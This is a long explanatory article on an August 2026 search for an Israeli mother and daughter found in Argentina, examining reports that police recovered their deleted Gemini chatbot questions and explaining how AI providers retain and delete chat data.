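# How police used chatbot conversations in the search for a missing mother and daughter, August 2026

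## What happened to the mother and daughter?

In August 2026 an Israeli mother and her adult daughter broke off contact with their family during a holiday in Vienna. The Israeli police, who at first feared an abduction, searched for them across several countries for most of a week. On 14 August an Israeli officer met the women on a long-distance bus in Argentina. They were in good health and had left by choice. The police did not suspect them of any offence, and the women were free to travel on after a short conversation.

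The case drew interest partly because of the women's reported conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot. Jewish News, in *Israeli mother and daughter found in Argentina*, relayed Israeli reports that they had asked it how to move elsewhere without leaving a trace. Israeli media also reported that police recovered the conversations after the women deleted them.

### What a chatbot is and what it stores

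A chatbot is a computer program that answers written questions in ordinary language. Gemini runs on a large language model, a statistical system that engineers train on an enormous amount of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. When someone types a question, the app sends it over the internet to the computers of the provider, the company that runs the chatbot. The model composes an answer there, and the app displays it. With each follow-up question, the model also receives the earlier exchange, so a fragment such as "and in winter?" still gets a sensible reply.

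People usually use Gemini while signed in to a Google account, often the one that holds their email. Under the ordinary settings, Google saves a chat history to that account, which records what the user typed and what the chatbot answered. A person can therefore start a conversation on a phone and continue it later on a laptop. The history can be viewed on any device signed in to the account, and Google also stores a copy on its own machines. The retention period, which is how long Google keeps its copy, can differ from how long the user can see the conversation.

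A chat history includes the conversation itself, with any photographs or documents the user added, and metadata that records the time of each message, the account, the type of device and the network address it came from. Investigators have also long used search histories, but a search is usually a few keywords. People tend to write to a chatbot in full sentences, explain their circumstances, and correct it when it misinterprets them, so a single conversation can contain a fairly complete account of what somebody was considering.

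The person who typed a question may not be the account holder, which matters when two people travel together. Jewish News attributed the questions to the mother and daughter jointly and did not specify whose account held them. Israel National News, citing Israel's Channel 12, reported that a relative gave the family the passwords to a computer and a tablet that the women had left at home, but it did not connect those devices with the Gemini conversations.

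### The trip and the search

The women flew to Prague on Tuesday 4 August, according to the Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, and went on to Vienna, where they rented an apartment. They sent relatives photographs and news of the trip until the evening of Friday 7 August, Cohen (2026) reported in *After weeklong search, missing Israeli mother and daughter found in Argentina*. Investigators last traced the women's phones on Saturday morning, near a railway station about two kilometres from the apartment, according to Tamari (2026) of the Israeli news site Ynet.

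They did not board their flight home, which was due to leave Prague on the evening of Tuesday 11 August. That day the family filed a missing-person report with the Israeli police, and Israel's representative to Europol, the European Union's police agency, arrived in Vienna to help. Investigators began with routine checks, according to Israel National News, asking hospitals about unidentified patients and considering a traffic accident. Police entered the apartment and found that the women's belongings were gone. Israel National News also reported on footage of the two leaving the building with their things and nobody else beside them.

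Within the Israeli police, the national crime unit, Lahav 433, and the Intelligence Division handled the search. They ran command centres in Israel and abroad around the clock. Austria's federal police, Israel's foreign ministry, the Israeli embassy in Vienna and officials of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also took part. Ynet put the Israeli operation at about 300 investigators and intelligence personnel. That number seems to have come from the police, who were describing their own success, and Ynet did not say how many people worked on the case full time or for how many days. It probably includes everyone who worked on the search at any point.

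Lahav 433 assigned the case to its economic-crime unit. The mother worked for a bank, and investigators wondered early on whether she had taken money from it. The gag order that police obtained on Wednesday 12 August named the unit, and rumours of embezzlement spread across social media. The bank denied that any money was missing, and police ruled out theft after contacting the bank.

It is unclear how long the police believed the women had been abducted. Tali Bankin, who heads an Interpol unit in the Israeli police, said in an interview reported by Israel National News that abduction was the initial working assumption and that investigators understood only later that the women had planned their departure. A senior official told Ynet that investigators had reached that view early on, and another police source said it had been clear from the beginning. But during the search, a police source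 told Haaretz that the visit was entirely innocent and that the women had no reason to disappear. That remark fits Bankin's account better, and the claim that the plan was clear from the beginning looks like hindsight.

Some of the evidence suggested planning. The mother had withdrawn a substantial sum of her own money in cash before the trip. The women had deleted apps and information from their phones, and investigators found messages from several days before the flight in which the daughter supported her mother, according to Ynet. The mother's one call to the Israeli consulate in Vienna, which nobody answered, fitted less well with a plan. The police told Ynet that they did not know why she had called.

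By Friday 14 August the search had shifted to South America. Police officials told Tamari that day that "the indication was received a few hours ago," but on the Sunday Bankin said the first indication that the women were in Argentina had come several days earlier. Both statements can be true if Bankin was referring to the women's presence in the country and the officials were referring to the bus they took there. The movements of the Israeli police representative for South America support this reading. His superiors sent him from Mexico to Argentina, a flight of about nine hours, after establishing that the women were on the continent. Within hours, police then learned that the women had landed in Buenos Aires and boarded a bus for another destination. It is harder to establish what part the Gemini conversations and a flight record played in this.

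That Friday, Austrian police said the women had left the country on their own and that nothing pointed to a violent crime. Shortly afterwards, Israel announced that they had been on the bus and were safe.

Accounts differ on who reached the women first. Cohen credited the Argentine police, while some of Ynet's coverage credited the Israeli representative. According to another Ynet report from the same weekend, the representative arrived after the women had been found, which supports Cohen's account. Argentine authorities made clear that the Israeli police had no independent power to investigate in their country, so the representative's conversation with the women had to be brief and they had to agree to it. He asked whether anyone was threatening them and whether they were in danger, found no sign of a crime, and let them go. He helped the daughter phone relatives late that night. She told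 them that she and her mother were safe and had left voluntarily, and apologised for the worry they had caused.

### Where the reports disagree

Police had located the women by Friday 14 August, Argentine time, if the timestamps on news articles are accurate, though some reports date the discovery to Saturday 15 August. The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, gave early Saturday morning, citing AJN, a Jewish news agency in Argentina. But Tamari's report that police had located the women is timestamped 20:48 UTC on Friday, which was 17:48 in Argentina and 23:48 in Israel. About two hours earlier, at 21:54 Israeli time, Israel National News' *Missing Israelis left Vienna for Argentina via Germany, reports say* (2026) still described them as missing. Because the news broke just before midnight in Israel, many people there would have read it on Saturday, which may explain the later date.

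The reports agree on the kind of bus but do not establish exactly where it was. The Israeli police and most outlets put it in Buenos Aires. Cohen wrote only of a long-distance bus in Argentina, and Ynet reported that the women had already travelled on from their point of arrival towards a destination that the police would not disclose. The Jerusalem Post (2026) combined the two and described an intercity bus in Buenos Aires. A long-distance bus can be stopped before it leaves the city, and Buenos Aires is also the name of the province around the capital, so a bus that had left the city could still have been "in Buenos Aires".

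News reports differ on the women's route, which matters because investigators treated it as a sign of intent. Police told Ynet that the women bought replacement phones in Czechia at the start of the trip, went on to Vienna, then travelled to Germany and flew from there to Argentina. The JC also reported that they bought the phones before going to Vienna. Jewish News instead reported that the women left Vienna, returned to Prague, switched off their old phones there and began using new ones bought in that city. The JC named Frankfurt as the German stop, and The Jerusalem Post said it was "apparently" Frankfurt.

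Ynet's order of events is more likely. The old phones' last known position was near a station in Vienna, which is hard to reconcile with the women switching them off later in Prague. Israeli media also reported a train journey from Vienna to Germany, with no Czech detour. But both versions rely on unnamed officials or unnamed media reports, and neither is supported by a receipt, ticket or border record that an outsider could check.

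The same disagreement affects the videos that the women filmed in Vienna for their family. Police told Ynet that the women sent the videos only after reaching another country, believed to be Germany, to give the impression that they were still in Austria. Jewish News reported that one video was sent from Prague. Neither account gives the time when the family received the videos, so the order of events is not fully clear. If relatives lost contact on Friday evening and the phones were still in Vienna on Saturday morning, a video sent from Germany must either have arrived after the supposed loss of contact or have come from another device. The police theory of a deliberate delay may well be correct, but there are not enough published details to confirm it.

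Reports also differ on how long the women had been planning. Jewish News, citing Israeli reports, said a month or somewhat more. In October Kikar HaShabbat, a Hebrew news site, reported that investigators had found that the mother had prepared carefully for more than a year. The shorter figure may refer to practical arrangements and the longer one to the first financial steps, though neither outlet drew that distinction.

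### Why they left, and their return

Ynet reported that the police investigation found the women had planned to disappear because of "personal circumstances involving money", and police came to see financial distress as a likely central factor. But on Saturday 15 August a senior official told Ynet that the motive was unclear. Israel National News reported that weekend that financial difficulty was one possibility among several and that investigators had reached no final conclusion. Later in August the press reported the debt explanation with more certainty, mainly because of a Channel 12 report based on people familiar with the case.

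The women reportedly denied that they had left because of debts. When the police representative asked, they said, "No. We just want to leave everything," according to Channel 12's account, as relayed by Jewish News. Kan, the Israeli public broadcaster, reported that the mother told him she wanted a fresh start. Both remarks reached the public second-hand. The women made them beside a bus, to a police officer they had not expected to meet, and they may not have wanted to discuss their finances with him. But even if they had debts, that does not establish why they left. The two accounts could both be true if money trouble was part of what they wanted to get away from, but this is a guess, because the women have not explained themselves.

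They stayed abroad for just over two months. On Wednesday 7 October they landed in Israel on a flight from Athens, hours after Israeli media had wrongly reported their arrest in Namibia. Before they landed, a police source said the women had broken no law, were free to leave and enter the country, and that no officers would be waiting for them, according to NEWSru.co.il. Their return did not surprise the family. The mother's brother told N12, Channel 12's news site, that she had been in touch and had said she would come back, without giving a date. People close to the family said the two had come home to recover.

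The women made their first public statement on 13 October. They told Turgeman (2026), also writing for Ynet, that they were going through the hardest period of their lives, had never asked for publicity and had not wanted to worry anyone. Their lawyer asked a television satire programme the same day not to broadcast a sketch about them. Israelnetz's *Über Wien nach Argentinien* (2026), published in Germany on 14 October, reported that they had asked the media to respect their privacy and stop covering them. In their statement, the women did not explain why they had left or mention Gemini, but said they would tell their story when they felt emotionally able to.

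## What did the chatbot conversations reveal, and did they lead police to the women?

The reported questions suggest that the women were preparing to leave and did not want anyone to follow them. The questions probably helped police see that the departure was planned, and one may have drawn attention to South America. But no published evidence connects the conversations with the bus, and other traces are enough to explain how police reached it.

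The claim that AI led police to the women dates from Saturday 15 August, the day after the search ended. N12 reported that police had found them partly because of their AI search history, which the women had tried to delete. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the report in English, added that the authorities had "recovered and traced enough information to locate them." Many later accounts followed this version, which is stronger than N12's.

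### The reported questions

The Jerusalem Post, citing N12, reported that the women asked a chatbot how to buy a phone without showing identification, how to remove apps that could reveal their location, and which South American countries had no extradition agreement with Israel. According to N12, they asked about the phone before buying one early in the trip, so they presumably asked at home or in the first days abroad.

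Jewish News, citing Israeli reports, lists a fourth question, about how to move elsewhere without leaving a trace. The Jerusalem Post's account of N12's reporting does not include it. It may be a separate question or a journalist's summary of the other three, since asking about anonymous phones, location apps and extradition amounts to much the same thing.

The number of newspapers that carried these questions is a poor measure of how well established they are. On 16 August The JC repeated the extradition question in almost the same words as The Jerusalem Post, which suggests a shared origin rather than independent confirmation. N12 is the only known origin of at least three of the four questions, and its own source is probably someone close to the investigation.

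The Jerusalem Post's account of N12's report mentioned only "AI". The Israeli news site Walla named Gemini on the morning of Sunday 16 August, in an article with two headlines. The one on the page translates as "The searches that gave them away" and credits Gemini with helping police find the women. The title in the browser tab says only that the searches "became a clue in the investigation" and attributes them to the mother alone, whereas The Jerusalem Post attributed them to both women.

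Walla and The Jerusalem Post both wrote of searches rather than conversations. This may only be a difference in wording, since many people call any question to a computer a search. It matters because a long conversation might include a budget, a preferred country and a date, while investigators would have learned little from three or four short queries beyond what the newspapers printed.

The extradition question is the hardest to interpret. Extradition is when one country hands a person over to another that wants to try or punish them. Police ultimately found no offence, so there were no grounds for extraditing the women. They may have thought a government could send them home because their family was looking for them, or they may have worried about the legal consequences of debts. They may also have asked for no particular reason.

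Early in the search, though, investigators could easily have read the question about countries without an extradition agreement as a sign of guilt. A police source told Ynetnews, Ynet's English edition, that when investigators learned where the mother worked, they immediately thought of Eti Alon, a bank employee convicted in one of Israel's most notorious embezzlement cases. Police later ruled out theft.

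Some accounts also mention a plan to take on new identities, but this should not count as something the chats revealed. The Jerusalem Post credited this detail to Kan and did not connect it with the chatbot. The same sentence in the Post reported that the mother told the police representative she wanted a fresh start, so the detail may have come from that conversation beside the bus.

### What nobody has published

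Nobody has published the conversations. The press paraphrased the questions, leaving out their exact wording, dates, order and context. If the women also asked Gemini about museums in Vienna or the weather in Prague, nobody had a reason to tell a journalist. The known questions are therefore a selection, probably chosen because they looked like preparations for an escape.

Gemini's answers are also unknown. It may have answered in detail, given only general information, refused or got the facts wrong. Asking it the same questions today would not show what it told the women, because its answers vary between attempts and Google changes the model over time. N12 reported that the women asked about buying a phone and then bought one. That sequence may be correct, but it does not show that they followed Gemini's advice. Police said the women had deleted some apps from their phones, but not whether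 Gemini had suggested removing them.

The largest gap is how police obtained the conversations. Ynetnews' *Want to disappear?*, published on 17 August, began by saying that the women's key mistake was to assume that deleting a conversation also removed it from the company's servers. It later traced the technology behind the case partly to how a device's own memory handles deleted files. Company servers and device memory are different places to find a deleted chat, and the next section explains both. The article ended by conceding that it was "unclear exactly what data police obtained" or what access they had, so its opening applied a general lesson about deletion to a case whose details were unknown. It quoted neither the police nor Google.

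Police may not have been the first to read the chats. Someone familiar with the details told Walla that friends and acquaintances of the family who had served in intelligence and cyber units joined the search in its first stage. Israel National News had reported that a relative supplied passwords to a computer and a tablet left at home. If either device was still signed in to the right Google account, a volunteer could have opened the history, or what remained of it, before any detective did. This is speculation, and it fits poorly with N12's report that the authorities recovered deleted material. But it would explain how police could have learned about the questions without getting anything from Google.

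Two Israeli police officials described the search publicly on Sunday 16 August. In her radio interview, Bankin said the breakthrough was the indication that the women were in Argentina, Israel National News reported, but she did not say where it came from. In a video, the police representative for South America described his own part in the search. Neither official mentioned a chatbot in the remarks the press reported. Police often avoid discussing their methods, so this omission is only weak evidence that the chats were unimportant.

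The closest thing to official acknowledgement came two months later, on 11 October, when Israel's Privacy Protection Authority, part of the justice ministry, ordered an inquiry into how videos and personal details of the women had reached the media. *Who leaked info?* (Harari, 2026) lists searches with AI tools among the exposed details, along with private messages and financial transactions. The authority's head, Gilad Semama, said the published material "apparently originated from the police investigation".

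That is some evidence that N12's information came from police, but the authority had reviewed press reports, and nothing suggests it had seen the investigation file or checked whether the women really asked those questions. It told the police's internal privacy inspector to find out how the material got out, whether officers had followed procedure, and what they had considered before approving publication. The Jerusalem Post noted that the authority had not determined that anyone violated the women's privacy, and that no findings had been announced.

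### The other traces

Police had several other kinds of evidence. The table lists them alongside the chats and gives the date of the press report for each, because police have not published when they learned these things.

| Trace | What it showed | When the press reported it | Could it reveal a location? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone signal near a Vienna railway station | Where the women's old phones were on the morning of 8 August | By 15 August | Yes, but only a past position in Vienna |
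| About 14,000 euros withdrawn in cash | The mother had more money with her than a short holiday normally requires | 15 August | No |
| Message from the daughter to the mother | The daughter supported her mother and would go with her | 15 August | No |
| Questions to Gemini | An interest in avoiding detection and in South America | 15 August | A continent at most, judging by the reported questions |
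| Names on a Lufthansa flight | Travel to Argentina | Evening of 14 August | Yes, the country |
| Inquiry in Argentina | The women had landed in Buenos Aires and taken a bus out of the city | 15 and 16 August | Yes, the bus |

The phone signal gave police an exact location, but it was nearly a week old when the search ended. It was probably useful mainly because the location was a railway station. Ynet reported that police saw Vienna as a transport hub from which the women could have reached many European countries, so the signal was consistent with a train journey but didn't show where they might have gone.

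The cash and the message were evidence that the women meant to disappear. A police source told Ynetnews that someone who leaves with such a sum probably does not mean "to come back after four days". The women's return flight was a week after they left Israel, so the source may have been thinking only of the stay in Vienna, but the sum is large even for a week. The message is weaker evidence, although police said it helped to establish that the women had planned to disappear. The part that Ynet published on the Saturday afternoon named no destination, and a daughter might write the same affectionate words before an ordinary holiday.

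The flight record is much more specific than the cash or the message, because it connects the women's names with a country and a date of travel. According to The Jerusalem Post, N12 reported on the Friday evening, citing Austrian media, that Austrian police had found their names registered on a Lufthansa flight to Argentina. The same report said they had taken a train to Germany and left Europe from there. "Registered" may mean only that they were booked on the flight, so police would still have needed to confirm that they had arrived.

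The final step took place in Argentina. The police representative said that once he knew the women had arrived, he made "a rapid inquiry" and realised they were travelling outside Buenos Aires, Ynetnews reported. He then drove after them with officers from the Argentine police and Interpol, according to Israel National News. He did not explain what the inquiry involved, but the information could have come from a passenger list, a bus station camera or a ticket clerk.

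The public learned about the flight record before the chatbot questions, but police may not have found them in that order. An Israeli gag order had covered the investigation since the Wednesday and was still in force on the Friday, when Austrian media made the flight public. Israeli journalists might have known about the chats for days and been unable to report them. An outsider would need the dates on which police first read the chats and first saw the flight record to know which came first.

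### How much the conversations contributed

The chats could have helped police by showing that the women had planned to leave, suggesting a direction, or giving their location. The evidence is strongest for planning, and there is almost none for location.

The chatbot questions help explain the other evidence of planning. A large cash withdrawal suggests a long absence but not necessarily a secret one, and people may delete apps just to make space on a phone. The purpose is much clearer when someone deletes several apps after asking which ones reveal a location. The questions also count against an abduction, because victims do not usually plan their own disappearance. They could not rule out coercion, though, because a person under pressure or fleeing somebody dangerous might ask the same things. The police representative still had to ask the women whether anyone was threatening them.

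Police do not seem to have relied on the chats for this conclusion. In Ynetnews accounts published that weekend, a police source and investigators cited the message, the cash, the deleted apps and the images from Vienna as signs of preparation. Israel National News gave a similar list. Neither list included the Gemini chats. Police may have left them out to protect a method, but N12 reported the questions the same day. I think they more likely regarded the chats as one sign among several.

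There is also some doubt about when police obtained the questions. During the search, a police source assured Haaretz that the trip was innocent, and the source would probably not have said this after reading a question about extradition. Perhaps police had not yet recovered the chats, or only a small team had seen them, or the source was deliberately misleading the press. If police recovered the chats late, investigators may already have concluded that the women had left by choice, based on the missing belongings and the footage of them leaving the apartment alone.

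The argument that the chats helped police work out where to look rests on the extradition question, the only reported question that mentioned any part of the world. N12's "partly" makes most sense here. An investigator who read the question might have asked colleagues to look for the women on flights to South America, and this might have led to the Lufthansa record. This is plausible, and if it happened, the chats saved police some time. But nobody has described it publicly, and the Austrian police, who reportedly found the names, could have searched for two known travellers on flights out of the region without any idea of the destination.

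The question was also weak evidence that the women would go to Argentina. It covered a whole continent, and its usefulness depended on which countries Gemini listed and whether the women paid attention to the list. Police believed the women planned to go on from Buenos Aires to another part of South America, so the question may have been about their final destination. In that case, officers who followed it closely could have waited in the wrong country.

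The chatbot conversations may have affected the urgency of the search more than its direction. Officials told Ynetnews that they feared losing the women if the pair continued to a country where police cooperation was more limited. A question in the chats about extradition agreements could have added to that fear, but so could the news that the women had just boarded a long-distance bus. The officials did not mention the chats when they explained their concern.

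Bankin's account fits the flight record better. She described an indication that the women were in Argentina, and police sent their representative there from Mexico, so they already had a particular country in mind. They could have identified it from a flight record, a border record or information from the Argentine authorities, but not from a question about South American countries in general, unless an unpublished part of the conversation named Argentina.

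Police could not have worked out which bus to stop from the reported questions, but the metadata might have helped them locate the women. If one of the women had signed in to the same Google account after landing, the record might have included a network address in Argentina, which would be consistent with N12's claim about tracing "enough information". But such an address usually gives only a rough location, often no more precise than a city, and no outlet reported that the women used Gemini after leaving Europe.

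Without the chats, police would still have had a flight to Argentina, a representative on his way there and Argentine officers who could make inquiries. They might have started looking at South America later, but they could have reached the bus by the same steps. Without the flight record or something like it, the reported chatbot questions would have narrowed the search only to South America, a continent of twelve countries. Police would have been searching a city of several million people that the women had already left if there had been no local inquiry.

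N12's "partly" is therefore defensible if it refers to an early hint or to the evidence of planning. Nothing published supports the stronger claim that police located the women by recovering their chats. Of Walla's two headlines, the one that called the searches a clue is closer to the evidence.

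## How can a deleted chatbot conversation still be read?

A deleted chatbot conversation disappears from the screen at once, but the provider takes longer to erase it from its servers. Google generally takes about two months to erase deleted Gemini chats. The search for the mother and daughter lasted less than a week. If they deleted their chats shortly before the trip or during it, Google probably still had a copy when police began looking. Nobody has said whether police obtained that copy.

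### Where a message leaves copies

Deleting a Gemini chat would not clear any record kept by the phone's keyboard, which is a separate app. Some keyboards save typed text, so the keyboard may record some of the user's words before Gemini sends them. This record would contain only the user's side of the conversation. GMDSOFT, which sells digital forensics software, advertises that its tool can read keyboard records after a suspect has deleted the messages themselves, but that is a sales claim about messaging apps in general.

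Chatbot apps differ in how much they save on the phone. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot keep conversations there as plain text, while Gemini keeps them on Google's servers, according to *Forensic and Privacy Analysis of LLM Mobile Apps* (2025), a summary of a study by Tyagi, Gong and Karabiyik. The Gemini app still holds a conversation in the phone's working memory while displaying it, and it may leave temporary files on the phone.

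Using Gemini in a web browser also leaves an entry in the browser's history, and sometimes temporary files that help pages load faster. Deleting the chat at Google does not clear either. The history entry shows when someone opened Gemini, but usually not what they asked.

Devices signed in to the account load the conversation from Google, so if the user deletes it on one device, it should disappear from the others when they next update. A computer that has been asleep or offline since the deletion might still have the old page open.

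The main copy of a Gemini conversation is in the user's Google account, in a log called Gemini Apps Activity. Google saves chats there when the Keep Activity setting is on, which is the default for adults. It saves a phone's location in the log only as an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the guidance published with it. A log entry made in Buenos Aires could therefore have placed the women in part of the city, but not on a particular bus.

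A Gemini user can delete one exchange, a day's activity or the whole log, but some related material stays. A public link to a shared chat works until the user deletes the link separately. Text exported to Gmail or Google Drive also remains, as do records in other Google services, such as search history. Until the user deletes the whole account, Google also keeps some information about how often they use Gemini.

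When a user deletes the log entry, Google first removes the data from view and then makes repeated passes through its storage systems to erase it, according to its general retention policy. This usually takes around two months, often including a recovery period of up to a month in case the user deleted something by mistake. Encrypted backups, which Google keeps in case of a disaster, can hold the data for up to six months.

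Google can keep Gemini chats selected for human review for up to three years after the user deletes the originals, longer than any other copy. Reviewers read a subset of chats to judge whether Gemini's answers were inaccurate or harmful. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, which makes them a poor source for police looking for a named person, because police couldn't find them by looking up the account. A reviewed chat might still identify someone who had typed their name or travel plans into it.

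### How long providers keep deleted chats

Google's guidance dated 10 August 2026, the day before the family reported the women missing, gave the same 72-hour and three-year limits that Google had published by April 2024. The 72-hour limit covers chats held while Keep Activity is off and temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's chat history. Google keeps them for that time so that Gemini can reply in context and the company can handle system failures and check for abuse. If the user sends feedback about such a chat, Google can keep the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of conversation for as long as three years.

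Turning off Keep Activity affects only later chats. Earlier chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or the automatic deletion period ends. That period is 18 months by default, and the user can change it to three months, 36 months or no limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, keep deleted chats for a shorter standard period. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both give a limit of 30 days, with exceptions.

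| Provider | Ordinary chat after the user deletes it | Temporary chat | Copies that can last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About two months, and up to six in backups | 72 hours | Reviewed chats, up to three years |
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Chats already separated from the account, or needed for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (figure for business products) | Flagged chats, up to two years; chats used for training, up to five years without the user's identity |

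The figure for Claude's temporary chats, which Anthropic calls incognito chats, comes from the company's page for business customers. It too has an exception for chats that break Anthropic's rules. The consumer page gives no separate period for incognito chats. Anthropic also keeps feedback for five years and, for flagged chats, the scores from its automated safety checks for up to seven years.

For ordinary chats, OpenAI gives 30 days as the limit for deletion, whereas Google describes how long deletion generally takes and warns that faults or maintenance can delay it. OpenAI tells users that its support staff cannot restore a deleted chat, but the company may still hold the data during those 30 days. All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

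### A deleted Gemini chat, date by date

This example is invented because nobody has published the dates of the women's conversations. A user with the ordinary settings asks Gemini a question on 20 July 2026. A reviewer reads a copy of the chat a week later, and the user deletes the chat on 3 August, the day before the women flew to Prague.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2026 | Google saves the question and answer in the user's account |
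| 27 July 2026 | A reviewer reads a copy that Google has disconnected from the account |
| 3 August 2026 | The user deletes the chat, it disappears from view, and Google starts erasing it |
| Early September 2026 | The recovery period, if there is one, ends by about now |
| Early October 2026 | Google has generally finished erasing the chat from its main storage |
| Early February 2027 | The last encrypted backups should have expired |
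| Late July 2029 | Google's three-year limit for the reviewed copy ends |

The February date is six months after the day of deletion. Google does not specify when the six-month period starts. If it starts only after the main deletion is complete, backups could last until about April. If the user had never deleted the chat, Google would have automatically removed it from the account in January 2028.

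In this example, the family reports the women missing on 11 August, eight days after the deletion, and police find them three days later. Both dates fall within the possible recovery period, so there is no technical reason to assume that the chat had gone. However, Google does not say in its policy whether its staff would retrieve a deleted Gemini chat for police during that month, and the two-month figure comes from its general policy rather than a rule specific to Gemini.

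The family last heard from the women on the evening of Friday 7 August. Even a temporary chat from that evening would have reached Google's 72-hour limit on Monday 10 August, before anyone had filed a report. So if police did obtain the conversations from Google, those conversations were probably ordinary saved chats. That also fits reports that the women had tried to delete them, since a temporary chat leaves nothing in the history to delete.

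### When a court stops the deletion

A court can require a provider to keep conversations for much longer than its usual retention period. This happened to OpenAI in 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news publishers. The publishers wanted OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's answers as possible evidence, including those in conversations that users had deleted.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. At a hearing in January 2025 she asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws in many places gave them that option. By May the company had still not told her whether it would preserve those chats without an order, and the publishers had submitted evidence that there were a significant number of them.

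On 13 May 2025, the court in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The court did this partly to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

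OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order affected a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered the company's free service, its Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

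The two sides later agreed to end the order. On 9 October, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which released OpenAI from the general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI could resume normal deletion of new data, except for accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. It still had to keep the data it had already set aside, unless the user's request had come from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

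OpenAI described the remaining material as user data from April to September 2025. The order was issued in May, but some chats deleted in April would still have been on OpenAI's servers then, because the company normally has 30 days to erase a deleted chat. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data and that it had not given any of it to The New York Times. Israel is not among the exempted places, so a conversation that someone deleted there in the summer of 2025 could have remained on OpenAI's servers long after the 30 days, without appearing in the person's account.

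The order did not apply to Google, and no published account of the women's case mentions a similar order for Gemini. Police investigating a particular person would normally seek that person's data through a production order or an emergency disclosure, both far narrower than that order.

### What researchers have recovered from devices

Two short studies from Sungshin Women's University in Seoul, presented in December 2025, examined Gemini on Android phones. In the first, *Forensic Analysis of Gemini's Facilitation of Malware Generation and Distribution*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues read the phone's system log, a running record of what its apps are doing. The log showed when the user had sent a question, but had the word "REDACTED" in place of both the question and the answer. To read the text, the researchers had to use Google Takeout, which lets people download the data in their own account.

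The second team used a Samsung Galaxy Z Flip3. Kim, Yoo and colleagues reported in *Forensic Analysis of Data Leakage Indicators in Mobile Gemini User Content Interactions* that the account download contained the user's questions, the exact times they were sent, and Gemini's answers. The phone's log showed the name and location of a PDF file the user had uploaded. Neither team reported deleting a conversation and then trying to recover it. The first paper suggests that traces may survive deletion, particularly when a user has exported something to another Google service, but finding such traces is different from recovering the conversation from the phone.

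In *Ex Machina*, Comeaux, Spinosa and colleagues (2026) tested deletion more directly on six companion apps, whose chatbots play the part of a friend or partner. They ran the apps on a Google Pixel 8 simulated on a computer, with full access to the phone's files. They deleted messages, conversations or whole accounts, depending on what each app allowed, and looked for what remained.

Four of the apps stored conversations on the phone, and all four left deleted text behind. After the researchers deleted a Replika account, the app's main database was empty, but the full conversations were still in files meant for crash reports. When a conversation was cleared in Linky.AI, the app kept it and started a new one under a different number. In Persona.AI and Fantasy.AI, the messages were gone from the main database but remained in its write-ahead log, a file where the database records changes before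 making them permanent.

The other two apps, Character.AI and Kindroid, kept their conversations on servers. Comeaux and colleagues could download these conversations before deletion by using login credentials saved on the phone. After deletion, Character.AI's server no longer returned the deleted messages, and the credentials left by a deleted Kindroid account no longer worked. The researchers had no access to the companies' backups, so they could not tell whether the text had been erased or was still stored where they could not reach it.

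Gemini is closer to these last two apps because it keeps its chat history on servers. If the comparison holds, an investigator with only the phone would have trouble reading a deleted Gemini chat, but Google might still be able to read it. This is only a reasonable expectation, because Gemini was not among the apps tested and each company designs its own storage.

A user may also remove the whole app. Wanniarachchi Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, removed the ChatGPT app from a Windows 11 computer and copied the computer's working memory before and after. Both copies contained part of an email that ChatGPT had written for them. They had not restarted the computer, and a restart would normally clear that memory. Traces in the Windows settings database survived a shutdown, but they mainly showed that the app had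 been on the computer. The researchers also found earlier prompts in a copy of the drive, but did not make clear whether those prompts had survived the app's removal.

Removing an app from a phone can also destroy the copy of a conversation stored there, but for a service like Gemini, the chat history would remain in the account.

### Does flash memory explain the recovery?

Ynetnews attributed the recovery of deleted data partly to flash memory, the type of storage used in phones and most recent laptops. Flash memory can make recovery possible because it cannot simply write new data over old data in the same place. When someone deletes a file, the device usually marks the space as free and erases it later. Until then, a specialist may be able to copy what is left.

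Encryption makes this much harder on a modern phone. The phone scrambles the data it stores, so a specialist who copies the memory chip cannot read the copy without the key. The phone's hardware protects that key, and much of the useful evidence is in online accounts rather than on the phone, according to a guide to phone forensics on the website Trackr.Live. Many phones also use a separate key for each file. Once the phone has discarded the key to a deleted file, even someone who knows the passcode cannot normally read what is left of the file.

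MOBILedit's *Deleted data*, a manual for a program that extracts data from phones, acknowledges similar limits. It says the program recovers the most deleted data from a complete physical copy of the storage, or from phones with older versions of Android or older apps. A complete physical copy includes the space marked as free, which an ordinary copy of the phone's files leaves out.

In the companion-app study, Comeaux and colleagues copied only files that still existed on a simulated phone. The deleted conversations survived because the apps had left them in crash reports and database logs, and encryption would not have stopped someone with the unlocked phone from reading those files. The ChatGPT email on the Windows computer was in working memory, which is separate from flash storage. Both teams recovered text after a deletion, but neither showed that it came from flash memory that had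 not yet been erased.

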